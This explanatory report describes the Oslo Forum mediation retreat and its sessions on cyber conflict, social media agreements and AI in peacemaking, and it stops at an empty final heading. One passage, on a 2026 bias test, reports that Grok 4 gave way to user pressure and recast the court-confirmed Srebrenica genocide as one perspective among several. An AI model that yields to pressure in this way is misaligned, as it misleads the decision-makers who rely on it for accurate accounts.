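# The Oslo Forum and its sessions on technology and AI

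## How the Oslo Forum works and what it publishes

The Oslo Forum is a two-day retreat for people who mediate armed conflicts. Mediators are third parties who help the sides in a conflict try to reach an agreement. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a private diplomacy organisation in Geneva, have hosted the forum near Oslo since 2003. Guests include mediators, such as UN envoys and foreign ministers, representatives of the sides, such as negotiators for governments and armed groups, and some academics and journalists. Attendance is by invitation and the discussions are private, but HD later publishes a report that leaves most remarks unattributed.

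Most of the programme concerns particular wars. A small part has dealt with technology: messaging apps in 2017, cyberattacks in 2019, artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023 and outer space in 2025. Outsiders can learn what mediators thought of these subjects only from agendas, guest lists and summaries, so what they learn depends on how the retreat runs and who writes it up.

### The hosts and the growth of the retreat

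The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) works to help prevent, mitigate and resolve armed conflict through dialogue, and its staff mediate in conflicts themselves. It runs the Forum mostly for professional reasons. According to *Rebooting mediation*, HD's report on the 2019 Forum, mediators work under pressure, seldom get time to reflect, and benefit from looking at conflicts other than their own. They also make contacts at the Forum, and many of the same people return. For example, Comfort Ero and Robert Malley of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation on conflict, and the BBC correspondent Lyse Doucet are on the guest lists for 2017, 2018 and 2019.

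The retreat is part of Norway's foreign policy. *Oslo Forum* (2022), published by the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls peace and reconciliation work a "cornerstone" of that policy. In the ministry's *Decision-makers and peace mediators gather at the Oslo Forum 2026* (2026), Foreign Minister Espen Barth Eide said Norway is relevant because of its long-term credibility and its close contact with key states. In 2025 Norway brought the foreign ministers of Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Egypt to the same event, which is useful to a small country whatever the discussions produce.

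The *Oslo Forum 2022 report* (2022) from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) describes the first Forum as a "modest meeting" of mediators. About 100 people attended in June 2015, according to HD's *Oslo Forum 2015 Meeting Report* (2016), and about 120 in 2019. The pandemic then forced the hosts to postpone the in-person event twice. It resumed in 2022 with more than 120 guests. Attendance grew to more than 130 in 2023 and, according to HD's *Oslo Forum 2024 Report* (2024), to more than 150 people from 60 countries in 2024. It fell to 140 in 2025.

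The two hosts sometimes give different attendance figures. For 2026, the ministry gave around 150 on the opening day, while the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2026) gave 140 after the event, which is probably more accurate. For 2025, the ministry's *Oslo Forum 2025* (2025) gave only "more than 100". By HD's count, the Forum has grown by about 40 per cent since 2015, but it is still small enough for a guest to find almost anyone else there within two days.

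### Two days behind closed doors

All discussions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not attribute it to anyone present. The hosts also keep most of the press out. *Peace brokers gather in Oslo again* (newsinenglish.no, 2018) reported that guests at that year's Forum, held at the Losby manor hotel, were promised confidentiality and that most sessions were closed to the media. In 2022 accredited journalists could use a press room for one morning. Some parts are public, such as the Norwegian prime minister's opening remarks in 2024, which were livestreamed.

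A typical programme opens with a plenary and then splits into two or three parallel sessions at a time, each lasting 75 to 90 minutes. The 2019 programme had six slots with three parallel sessions in each, so nobody could attend more than a third of them. Most sessions cover one country or region. Some lunch breaks include a lecture, such as one by the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2023. The 2015 programme also included a formal debate on whether a mediator should promote democracy and human rights or only stop the violence.

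Some sessions, called "mediation laboratories", bring together people who have dealt with a problem that recurs across many conflicts to compare their experiences. The format was in use by 2017, when there were two laboratories, one on putting peace agreements to a popular vote and one on diplomacy "in the age of WhatsApp". There were five in 2018. *The End of the Big Peace* (Buchhold, Harlander and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the five, in which former negotiators for armed groups talked about negotiating face to face with their old enemies. They had found the bargaining inside their own organisations harder than they expected.

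The hosts added tabletop exercises in 2024. Participants in these exercises work through an invented crisis step by step and have to choose a course of action, rather than just comment as they could on a panel. The subjects that year were ceasefires, climate and "the digital frontlines of conflict", according to HD's *Oslo Forum 2024 breaks ground in mediation amid immense strain* (2024). The environmental think tank adelphi ran the climate exercise with HD. The scenario was set in the Lake Chad Basin and tested how mediation and dialogue might better prepare a region for climate shocks, according to adelphi's *Oslo Forum 2024* (2024).

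Beyond the two-day Forum, HD and the ministry have held smaller regional retreats in Africa and Asia. HD also records a podcast, *The Mediator's Studio*, during the Forum. Well-known mediators speak on it under their own names, an exception to the Forum's usual rule. Martin Griffiths, then the UN's humanitarian chief, was the guest in 2023.

Then there are the meetings that appear on no programme. HD describes the Forum as a place where conflict parties, meaning the governments, armed groups and others directly involved in a conflict, can advance their negotiations. Lunch often lasts two hours. In 2017 both the Colombian foreign minister and the head of the FARC, the guerrilla movement that had just made peace with her government, were in the building. So were negotiators for the Philippine government and for the communist rebels it was still fighting, three months after backchannel contacts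 had restarted their talks. (A backchannel is a confidential line of communication that runs beside official talks or in place of them.)

The best-known case is from June 2015, when Taliban representatives and Afghan officials attended the same Forum while their forces were fighting each other in Afghanistan. Before a formal negotiation, each side would have had to settle whether it recognised the other, who could speak for whom and what they would discuss. Attending a conference about mediation required none of that, and either side could accurately describe it afterwards as attending a conference. One participant in 2023 described the general advantage of unofficial go-betweens: "You don't feel like you're taking a position".

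It is much harder to say what the encounter led to. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's anniversary volume, *Oslo Forum 2023* (2023), lists Taliban representatives and senior Afghan officials among past guests, but gives no date and no account of what passed between them. By the time of the 2019 Forum, the government, the Taliban and civil society were taking part in an intra-Afghan dialogue. The Taliban took control of the country in August 2021. Their representatives returned to the Forum in 2023 as the de facto authorities, and other guests challenged them over the education of girls. The 2015 contact did not produce a settlement. It may have made later contact easier, but no published evidence shows that it did.

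### What the reports can prove

HD's staff write the Forum report. *Peacemaking in a new era of geopolitics* (Buchhold, Harlander and colleagues, 2017) has four named authors, who were the Forum's project manager, a project officer, a project associate and an intern. The reports carry a disclaimer that the writers try to represent participants' views fairly but that the interpretation is their own. Some years the report also includes background papers, which are signed essays that introduce a subject. One in 2022, by HD's director for Francophone Africa, covered negotiating with jihadists in the Sahel, and one in 2024 covered ceasefires.

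The retreats have a policy of making no public recommendations, but their summaries contain plenty of advice without naming who gave it. In 2017 participants "encouraged donors to critically assess" programmes against violent extremism, and the 2019 cyber discussion ended with a call for work on norms. Readers cannot tell whether such advice, or the common phrase "participants agreed", reflects a consensus of forty people or the view of two persuasive ones whom nobody contradicted.

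An agenda still shows that the hosts thought a subject worth a session. A summary shows that someone made a particular argument to mediators in a given year, and the guest list shows who attended. The 2019 list includes Microsoft's senior director for digital diplomacy and a member of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a body that proposed rules for state conduct online. Both were probably in the cyber session, but attributing any of the arguments to them would be speculation.

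Coverage is also uneven. The 2017 report has a write-up of every parallel session, but only ten of the 17 sessions in 2018 and 14 of the 18 in 2019 were written up. The four missing from 2019 dealt with the Sahel, Myanmar, Central Asia and the cost of broken commitments. *Oslo Forum 2025* (Buiduong, Eschenbrenner and colleagues, 2025) drops the session-by-session format and groups the discussions by theme, which makes it even harder to tell which session an argument came from.

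### Secrecy and results

The Forum has good reason to meet behind closed doors. Eide told the Norwegian news agency NTB that the parties come because they trust Norway not to leak (*Ny runde med hemmelig fredsdiplomati i Oslo*, Teknisk Ukeblad, June 2026). A month before the 2019 Forum, a leak exposed talks in Oslo between the Venezuelan government and the opposition. Participants in the Forum's Venezuela session said the leak had put the negotiators under pressure and given an opening to people who wanted the talks to fail.

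Because of the same secrecy, outsiders cannot check who met whom at Losby or what they settled, and have little but the hosts' word on results. Eide told NTB that the 2022 deal to ship Ukrainian grain through the Black Sea followed initial talks at the Forum. The timing fits, since the Forum met on 21 and 22 June with Ukraine on the programme, and the deal was made in July. But the UN and Türkiye brokered the agreement, and Eide made the claim while answering domestic critics of Norway's peace spending. HD's own reports give different years for the deal, with July 2022 in the 2023 volume and 2023 in Buiduong and colleagues.

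Eide's other defence was that peace work is very cheap compared with a war. He said Norway spends 395 million kroner on direct peace work, or 0.68 per cent of its aid budget. That sum covers far more than the Forum and does not measure what the Forum achieves. He also argued that success should include things short of a peace agreement, such as access for a vaccination programme in rebel territory. This is reasonable, but it makes failure almost impossible for outsiders to establish. Mediators have acknowledged part of this problem. Many at the 2025 Forum expected backchannels to become more important, but the discussion also covered their risks, including limited transparency and parties who cannot be held to their promises.

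### How much of the agenda technology has taken

For five Forums there is a full agenda to count. The table leaves out plenaries, lectures and podcast recordings.

| Year | Parallel sessions | On technology | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 1 | Messaging apps and diplomacy |
| 2018 | 17 | 0 | – |
| 2019 | 18 | 1 | Cyber conflict |
| 2023 | 13 | 1 | AI in peacemaking and on the battlefield |
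| 2025 | 14 | 1 | Outer space |

That makes four sessions out of 72. Counting only the 14 sessions written up in 2019 slightly overstates the cyber session's share of that year's programme. No technology had a second parallel session in these years, so no group on the main programme had the chance to test an earlier group's conclusions.

All four technology sessions were held on the second day, at the same time as other sessions. Guests who chose the cyber session in 2019 missed discussions of Afghanistan and Nigerian vigilantes. The 2023 session on AI coincided with one on Ethiopia. The session on outer space was in the last slot of the 2025 Forum, at the same time as one on ceasefires, which many working mediators now spend their time on. Only a fraction of the guests therefore attended the technology sessions, and they were probably self-selected.

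Technology sessions are harder to count in the other recent years, because advance lists of topics are an incomplete guide to the agenda. The ministry's list for 2022 included private military companies and energy security but not technology. Before the 2024 Forum, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2024) announced sessions on ceasefires, maritime disputes and criminal violence, but its highlights left out the tabletop exercise on digital conflict. For 2026, the ministry named wars, humanitarian law and maritime security, and HD's *Global peacemakers gather at Oslo Forum to discuss the cost of war* (2026) added only a list of conflicts. Given the 2024 omission, the lack of technology in the 2022 and 2026 lists is not evidence that it was absent from those Forums.

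## Cyberattacks and social media as subjects for mediators

The 2019 session on cyber conflict was a mediation laboratory titled "Cyberspace: mediation's next frontier?". Participants thought mediators could carry private messages between a state that had suffered a cyberattack and the state it blamed. Social media has come up at the Forum as a separate problem, because rumours and publicity can damage peace talks themselves. Mediators have made more progress on social media, negotiating several agreements on what rival groups post online, while almost no ceasefire restricts hacking.

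### The 2019 session

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's 2019 Forum report summarises the session in two pages. Participants noted that the number of countries developing offensive cyber capabilities, the means to break into other people's computer systems and disrupt or damage them, rose from six in 2009 to thirty by 2019. This count is best read as a rough estimate, because the summary gives no source for it and governments seldom advertise such programmes. In November 2025, The Global Observatory's *Adapting Peacemaking to Conflict in the Digital Age* put the number of countries that had or were developing these capabilities at about 50.

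By 2019, many private groups could carry out the same kinds of attacks as states, and governments commonly used them as proxies. Participants expected 5G mobile networks to connect more household appliances to the internet, giving attackers more targets. According to The Global Observatory, armed groups were also developing cyber capabilities by 2025, though more limited ones than states had, and AI was likely to strengthen states' capabilities.

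Some participants also wanted to discuss fake news, social media and cyber terrorism. The experts advised them to use "cyber conflict" only for unauthorised access to computer and infrastructure systems. That definition covers wiping a hospital's records but not spreading a false story about the hospital. The advice was sensible because the two problems need different remedies. Hackers usually hide, while people who spread propaganda want an audience and often post under their own names.

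Participants also asked whether mediators need advanced technical skills. They agreed that a mediator should know the basics and have access to experts who know the possible solutions. Mediators already work this way on other subjects. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's 2023 report, during the 2022 grain deal the International Maritime Organization clarified the legal precedent for the operation, which helped secure insurance for the ships.

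Mediators may find it harder to bring in cyber experts. The UN's political affairs department (DPPA) wrote the practice note *Addressing the Malicious Use of Information and Communications Technologies in Mediation Processes* (2024) for mediators, in collaboration with HD and the university ETH Zurich. It warns that intelligence agencies, which run many malicious cyber operations, may refuse to admit to them or to join the talks.

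### Complaining in private

The session's main argument was about attribution, which means identifying who carried out a cyberattack and deciding whether to say so publicly. Experts said many governments and companies could identify attackers with significant accuracy but were reluctant to discuss or pool what they knew, because that would reveal sources and trade secrets. Naming the attacker publicly was a political decision, since it could increase the pressure to retaliate. A discreet message to the suspected state would let the victim complain without that pressure.

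Suppose two neighbouring states dispute a border, and someone wipes the customs database at one state's main port, leaving lorries queuing for two days. Investigators trace the attack to a military unit in the other state. If the attacked state's government announces this, its opponents will ask how it plans to respond, and doing nothing will look weak. The neighbour will deny everything in public and then find it hard to back down. If a mediator carries the message privately instead, the government can say that it knows who did it and will keep quiet as long as it does not happen again. The neighbour can call off the unit without admitting anything.

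A cyberattack may do damage that the government behind it did not intend. UN DPPA cites a reported American intrusion in Syria in 2012 that accidentally took the country's internet offline, and NotPetya, malicious software that hit Ukraine in 2017 and may have caused $10 billion of damage worldwide. A government whose software has spread further than it intended might admit this privately, but it has little reason to do so in public.

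If the investigators are wrong, a private accusation does less harm than a public one, because the government can drop it without a humiliating retraction. But independent researchers cannot check the evidence behind a private accusation. The neighbour will also ask for proof, and showing it may reveal how the investigators got it, the same problem that stops governments from pooling their findings. A technical expert whom both sides trust could examine the evidence for them, but the 2019 summary does not cover who would judge it.

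If the investigators are right, the neighbour will probably still deny it, and the complaint will alert its hackers, who can then cover their tracks. The victim can still go public, but threatening to do so turns a quiet complaint into an ultimatum. Participants in the same session said that states known to break international law in cyberspace face too few consequences, and that this emboldens others. A secret complaint may calm one crisis, but it does nothing to discourage other states, because they never hear of it.

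If a private group wiped the database, the government would do better to ask the neighbour to find the hackers and shut down their servers than to make an accusation. Some states already had arrangements for such requests. In 2013 Russia and the United States set up technical, military and presidential channels for cyber incidents, and in 2015 China and the United States promised timely responses to each other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity. But a government that secretly sponsors the hackers can agree to investigate and then delay. UN DPPA notes that it is still hard to establish how independent such a group is.

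The argument therefore works best when the accused government controls the attackers and the public has not yet blamed anyone. It is much weaker once an attack has caused a blackout in the capital and a security company has publicly named a suspect. The 2019 summary has no example of a mediator carrying such a message, although a successful case might well stay secret.

Participants also thought that two governments whose political talks had stalled might still agree to discuss cyber issues, and that this could open a channel between them. A related suggestion from the Forum's session on Korea was that North Korea's cybercrime might give China and the United States some common ground. However, they would be using that common ground to put pressure on North Korea, which is quite different from mediation.

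### Rumours and publicity

Ngozi Amu, head of research at the UN office for West Africa and the Sahel, whom HD interviewed for the 2023 report, was worried that false reports can sway the conflict parties and reduce trust that mediators have taken a long time to build. She cited a 2018 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that falsehoods spread six times faster than the truth on Twitter. The study covered Twitter in general, so it does not show how often rumours have harmed negotiations. AI-generated fakes have since added to the falsehoods online.

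Lisa Golden, director of the Norwegian foreign ministry's peace and reconciliation section, was more concerned about publicity. She said news now passes between a peace process and the public in real time, which makes it hard for the parties to meet discreetly and do preliminary work. An accurate report can do this damage as easily as a false one, as the Venezuelan negotiators found when their talks in Oslo leaked in 2019. Golden also saw benefits, since digital tools have helped some peace processes reach people in remote areas.

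It is hard to counter rumours and keep talks secret at the same time. A mediator can answer a false report with a quick, accurate statement, preferably from both sides. But if the rumour is that two enemies have met in secret, and they have, the mediator cannot honestly deny it, and confirming it would end the secrecy. One participant in a 2023 session on criminal groups recommended keeping negotiations confidential at first and presenting a strong public account when ready, which works only if nobody leaks them first.

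The 2024 tabletop exercise on digital conflict probably touched on these problems. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD)'s summary of that year's report mentions the exercise alongside the growing impact of social media on peace processes, but doesn't describe its scenario, decisions or results. HD ran a better-documented exercise five months earlier with UN mediation staff and Build Up, a digital peacebuilding organisation. In it, mediators, ceasefire specialists and technical experts worked out how they would monitor promises about social media. The organisers offered the materials to other teams, so the Oslo exercise may have used a version of them, but this is a guess.

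### A social media agreement in Nigeria

By then, HD had been negotiating social media agreements for several years. In these agreements, rival groups promise to restrain what they and their supporters post online. The best-documented case is from Bassa, a local government area in Plateau State, central Nigeria, where rumours, insults and graphic images of violence had worsened tensions among the Bache, Fulani and Irigwe communities.

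The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *HD brokers landmark social media peace agreement in central Nigeria* (2021) reports that HD held three months of EU-funded dialogue with 36 youth representatives of the three groups. The representatives raised the subject in their own communities, formed a network to identify how people in Bassa misused social media, and developed commitments in response. They signed the agreement on 19 July 2021. *Fulani, Irigwe, Bache youths sign social media peace agreement*, a report in the Nigerian newspaper Daily Trust, describes the three months as training, which suggests that HD was teaching the signatories as well as mediating between them.

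Joseph Lengmang, who ran the state government's peace agency, said at the ceremony that young people were at the forefront of violence, "whether it's physical or virtual". That was a good reason to start with them. Starting with them also limited the agreement, because 36 young people could promise to behave well and to persuade others but could not make commitments for politicians, elders or strangers posting from another state.

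The agreement set up a body to monitor it. Conciliation Resources' *Including digital technologies in peace agreements* describes the body's duties, which are to meet regularly, write reports and contact social media platforms about violations. If someone posts an old photograph from another country and claims it shows a new killing in Bassa, for example, members from all three communities can deny it together and ask the platform to remove it. HD has also been testing "trusted partner" links between Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the monitoring bodies for its agreements.

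There is little evidence of results. Haggai Phillip Sorongu, of the Irigwe delegation, said at the signing that the programme had "drastically reduced the violent content in our social media space". He gave no figures, and because the agreement was only hours old, he must have been talking about the three months of dialogue. Neither HD's announcement nor Conciliation Resources' account gives the number of harmful posts or violent incidents before and after.

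HD later facilitated election-related agreements in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Indonesia, Kosovo and Thailand. According to the Global Observatory, there is "growing evidence" that digital agreements can help to prevent conflict, but its examples show mainly that rivals will sign them and provide little evidence of what happens afterwards.

*Monitoring of Social Media Provisions in Peace Agreements*, a 2024 paper by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) that came out of the January exercise, attributes the limited effectiveness of these provisions partly to unclear aims and a lack of arrangements for carrying them out. Many agreements are also vaguely worded. In a 2017 ceasefire in South Sudan, the parties promised not to use social media to "foment ethnic or sectarian hatred", so anyone monitoring it would first have to decide which posts did that. HD and its partners suggest looking for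 something more like "10 specific terms denoting hate used by four specific accounts".

They also suggest that monitors may have to concentrate on accounts that clearly belong to the signatories. This is practical, but it leaves out anonymous supporters, who may be doing most of the damage. Monitors must also choose between acting as a "watchdog", which holds violators to account, and a "guide dog", which helps the parties resolve incidents. A watchdog may deter more violations but could also derail a peace process over a minor one, while a guide dog may end up tolerating repeated abuse. The guide dog looks more realistic for a promise like the one in Bassa, which depends on goodwill.

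### Why ceasefires rarely cover hacking

Several ceasefires, including those in Kenya in 2008, Libya in 2020 and Ethiopia in 2022, have a clause on hostile media or hate speech. According to The Global Observatory, nobody has systematically monitored or evaluated what these clauses achieved. *Toward a Digital Ceasefire?* (Dewan, 2026), which summarised an October 2025 discussion at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference separate from the Oslo Forum, found that almost no ceasefire or peace agreement mentions offensive cyber operations or internet shutdowns.

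Negotiators are reluctant to add a technical subject like cyberattacks to the talks, largely because time is short and ending the bombing is more urgent to the people living under it. The parties also have good reason to keep using cyberattacks, which are cheap and easy to deny. Some attackers are criminals or volunteer hackers who take no part in the talks.

Violations are also hard to prove. Participants in Paris said that attributing an attack by traditional methods can take months or years, which sounds much more pessimistic than what the experts said in Oslo in 2019. Both groups could be right, because an intelligence agency may be confident about who attacked without being able to show its evidence, while a ceasefire monitor needs a finding that both sides will accept, and needs it before someone retaliates.

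Some participants in Paris also feared that cyber terms would endanger the ceasefire. Negotiators tend to keep ceasefires simple because each extra rule is another that a party could break, and a party that wanted to resume fighting could use a hack as an excuse. Others replied that parties constantly violate ceasefires already, and that leaving out digital attacks ignores what civilians experience. A separate agreement could state that breaking the cyber terms would not end the ceasefire, but it would double the diplomatic work, so participants thought an annex to the main agreement was more likely.

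UN DPPA advises mediators to be selective about including cyber terms in ceasefires. Such terms probably belong only where attacks seriously harm civilians, obstruct life-saving aid or significantly affect the conflict. This advice is reasonable because individual cyberattacks in wartime have so far mostly had temporary effects, and conventional weapons still do more lasting damage to infrastructure. The case for selectivity is weaker when attacks form a long campaign. The CyberPeace Institute, a research organisation, had recorded 666 incidents in Ukraine and 331 in Russia by January 2024, less than two years after the full-scale invasion.

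In most cases, the department recommends starting with confidence-building measures, practical steps that lower the risk of misreading the other side. The parties might acknowledge that cyber operations are happening, declare that they intend to stop, or agree whom to call after an incident. A later peace agreement could commit them to removing malicious software from each other's networks. Monitoring would focus more on managing incidents and preventing escalation than on proving guilt. Participants in Oslo wanted discreet messages to serve a similar purpose in 2019, but these measures would set up a channel before an attack.

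Internet shutdowns are easier to negotiate over because it is usually obvious who ordered them, and outsiders can check internet traffic to see whether service has returned. They fall outside the definition that the experts recommended in 2019, since a government that switches off the network in its own territory is not breaking into anyone's system. In the November 2022 ceasefire with the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the Ethiopian government promised to restore essential services in Tigray. By early January the state telecoms company had announced that 27 towns and cities were back on the network.

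A shutdown can also hinder a ceasefire. During truce talks in Myanmar's Rakhine state in 2022, the leaders of the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, had trouble discussing the terms with their field commanders because the network was down. A mediator could give a government this practical reason to restore service, since commanders need to hear about a truce before they can observe it. Many governments will still object that shutdowns are a national security matter outside a mediator's role. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted at least 74 shutdowns in conflict zones in 2023 and a record 114 conflict-related ones in 2025.

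## Artificial intelligence in mediation and on the battlefield

On 14 June 2023 the Forum held a 75-minute session on AI. Participants worried about forged peace agreements and warships that fire without a human decision. They hoped AI could bring more people into peace processes and help monitor ceasefires. Since then, propagandists have forged statements and battlefield footage in the war in Ukraine, and AI has helped Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agree on joint demands. Governments have still not agreed on a treaty to control autonomous weapons.

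### The 2023 session

The session was called "Artificial Intelligence in peacemaking and on the battlefield: what can mediators do?". The advance notice, the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Twentieth anniversary of Oslo Forum* (2023), had mentioned only AI's potential role in resolving conflicts. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's 2023 report, the group heard a plea to look beyond "killer robots" to the AI already affecting war and peacemaking.

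Participants imagined that someone might use generative AI, which produces text, images and video on request, to forge a peace agreement or a public figure's endorsement of one. They also imagined that a fully autonomous naval vessel might open fire by accident and cause an escalation. The hopeful examples were digital dialogues, which can include people who would never get a seat at the talks, and the use of satellite images and other location data to monitor ceasefires.

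Several guests that year had relevant expertise. Rebecca Finlay ran the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. Kerstin Vignard worked on science diplomacy and technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, and Xu Manshu worked on cyberspace governance at the Shanghai Institute for International Studies. Adam Cooper was HD's director for digital conflict. All four may well have attended the session, but remarks are unattributed under the Forum's rules. Nobody on the guest list was from a company that builds AI models.

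One speaker complained that "the discourse right now is all about negativity" and wanted peacemakers to talk more about good uses of AI. Another thought caution was overdue, saying, "We're finally getting round to talking about the risks." The first speaker had a practical point, since a mediator who hears only about autonomous weapons may never try a translation tool that would help. But mediators depend on the trust of people at war, and after a single failure they could lose access that took years to win, so it makes sense for them to adopt new tools more slowly than a business would.

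A speaker also argued that AI is "not good or bad or neutral", because it reflects human choices, market forces and people's biases. Developers decide which languages a program handles well and what it will refuse to do before anyone uses it, and users may not know about those decisions. This is true even though, as the usual counterargument points out, the same software can serve peace or war. A program that finds burned villages in satellite images, for example, could help a ceasefire monitor or an artillery officer.

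### Forged statements

In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread AI-generated videos in which two Ukrainian lawmakers appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that the videos drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The videos resemble the forged endorsement that participants had imagined. View counts do not show how many people believed them. Even so, if either lawmaker ever does propose talks, some voters will already associate that lawmaker with surrender, and others will assume that the proposal is also fake.

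Forgers can also distort the facts that negotiators bargain over. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Russian military units were using AI-generated videos to fake the capture of Ukrainian towns, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). Many ceasefires freeze the front line where it stands, so a side that falsely claims to hold a town could use that claim to argue for keeping it. Mediators would need independent evidence of which side's forces were there.

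Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that generative AI lets every side cast lasting doubt on documented events. They begin with the American strikes that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Similarly, a commander who accepted a truce on camera can later say that the video is fake.

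A forged agreement would be easier to make than any of these videos, because it needs only plausible text and copied signatures. Suppose two sides are negotiating in secret and a forged draft appears online, giving away a disputed province. Denying only that clause would suggest that the rest is real, and publishing the true draft would end the secrecy. The two sides could agree at the start that no text is authentic unless both release it through the mediator. A forgery could still spread, but journalists could ask the mediator whether it was authentic.

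### A digital dialogue, step by step

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues ran a dialogue from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders, and described it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). More than 100 people took part, in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel.

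There was too little trust to start with a joint discussion, so each group first held its own. Participants named "red lines" they would not cross themselves and lines they would not accept the other side crossing. Some matched. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had listed talk of deporting Palestinians as a line they would not cross. The organisers reported such matches to all the groups before the joint dialogue, which about 120 people joined.

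The data for the joint dialogue came from participants, who anonymously answered open questions in Hebrew, Arabic or English on an online platform called Remesh and voted on one another's answers. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers had approved the questions. Google Translate put each answer into the other languages as it arrived.

Nobody could vote on every answer, so the software predicted the missing votes from those that people had cast. It then searched for answers with support in all three groups. One method scored each answer by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. An answer with 95, 90 and 40 per cent support scores 40, and loses to one with 70 per cent in every group. This method can reject a good answer because of one wrong prediction about a small subgroup, so the team added another, taken from the Community Notes feature on the social network X. It fits the votes to a formula:

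*predicted vote = overall tendency to agree + this voter's tendency to agree + the answer's general appeal + (the voter's position × the answer's slant)*

If Israelis like an answer and Palestinians dislike it, the last term accounts for the difference, so the answer's general appeal measures the support that does not depend on a voter's side. The team kept answers with high appeal and little slant, along with those that scored well under the first method.

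Next, one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models sorted the selected answers into distinct ideas and drafted a statement for each, keeping the participants' own words where possible. Language experts compared the drafts with the original answers, and reviewers from each side had to agree that the drafts were fair. Finally, all the participants voted on every statement, with no AI involved. Konya and colleagues estimate that the model did in hours work that can take months when several parties draft a sensitive text together.

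Five demands to world leaders each had at least 90 per cent support in every group. Participants ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. A separate message to people in the region called for an end to occupation and settlement expansion, and had at least 84 per cent support in every group.

The final vote is the best reason to trust these results, because it would have exposed a statement the software got wrong, but it could not bring back a good idea the software had dropped earlier. Nobody checked the live translations before people voted on them, so an answer might have failed because of a bad translation. The method also favours bland statements, as Konya and colleagues acknowledge. It is much easier to agree that leaders should recognise both sides' trauma than to agree on a border.

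The participants had chosen to take part and already worked for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general think. Konya works for Remesh. The researchers did not compare the process with an ordinary facilitated meeting, which might have produced the same demands. The Alliance could use the demands in its advocacy, but the researchers report no government decision that changed as a result.

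Some of the progress came from ordinary conversation. One Israeli red line was "the justification for the attack on October 7th", and some people feared this would rule out any discussion of why the attack had happened. A small group of Israelis and Palestinians resolved this by agreeing that it was acceptable to explain the attack's causes but not to justify it.

Mediators already use similar tools. The UN has run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh, including one that its envoy Stephanie Williams held during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. CMI, a Finnish mediation organisation, has consulted young people in Yemen over WhatsApp and displaced women in Sudan through an AI-enabled platform, according to the Centre for International Law's *Peace in the Age of AI* (2026). CMI's *New Practical Guidance Note Examines How Digital Tools Can Support Inclusive Peace* (2026) recommends combining digital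 tools with face-to-face work, and warns that surveillance and exclusion tend to affect women and marginalised groups most.

### Satellites and ceasefires

AI can also speed up the search for ceasefire violations. *Near–Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) describes a system that looks for burned areas in commercial satellite images with three-metre resolution. It learns from the images without labels of earlier fires, which is useful in a war zone where few people can check on the ground. The researchers designed it to catch as many fires as possible while keeping false alarms manageable.

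A ceasefire monitor would still have to examine each alert. A satellite image may show that a village has burned, but it will rarely show who set the fire or whether it started by accident. Shootings and arrests may leave no trace visible to a satellite. The system is therefore more useful for deciding where to send monitors than who broke the truce.

Rafael Dean Brown, who advised Qatar's delegation in the Colombian talks in Doha, suggested combining satellite alerts with drones and security cameras. At the Centre for International Law's webinar in May 2026, he also warned that such monitoring can damage trust and privacy unless the law limits it and the community consents. People who have lived under state surveillance may see little difference between a peace monitor's camera and the army's.

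### Bias and bad timing

Mediators may also ask a chatbot to summarise a conflict or suggest neutral wording. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine model configurations from four companies in 90 conversations each. An answer failed if it could seriously mislead decision-makers, for example by treating genocide denial as a valid opinion. Failure rates ranged from 6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to 47 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. All the models faced the same scenarios, so a gap this large supports the Oslo speaker's claim that AI is not neutral.

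Most models did much worse when users pressed them for balance. Five of the nine configurations failed in 80 to 100 per cent of these conversations. In one conversation, a user asked Grok 4 to present the Srebrenica genocide, which international courts have confirmed, as an open question. The model removed the word "genocide" from the title and later presented the term as one perspective among several.

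This is awkward for mediators, who often have to ask for balance and sometimes have good reason to avoid a loaded word. Konya and colleagues, for instance, deliberately left "occupation" out of their account of the conflict, although the participants used it in a joint statement. But a mediator who receives a falsely balanced briefing may not know what has been left out.

Each of the test's results for pressure is based on only 15 conversations, all in English, and Claude Sonnet 4, the AI model that judged the answers, was also one of the models tested. Developers have since released newer models. The failures under pressure can probably be fixed, because Claude Sonnet 4 failed only 7 per cent of the pressure conversations when it had extra time to reason. For now, mediators should test a model on the conflict they are working on. The worst average scores in Kryshtal's test were for Israel-Palestine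 and Russia-Ukraine, two conflicts with heavy news coverage.

Models have also struggled to judge when a mediator should speak. In *CC-Mediation* (2026), a test based on cross-cultural disputes, they picked the right moment less than a third of the time, largely because they favoured certain points in a conversation regardless of what people said. More training consistently improved their timing, so this weakness may not last.

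### Confidentiality and suppliers

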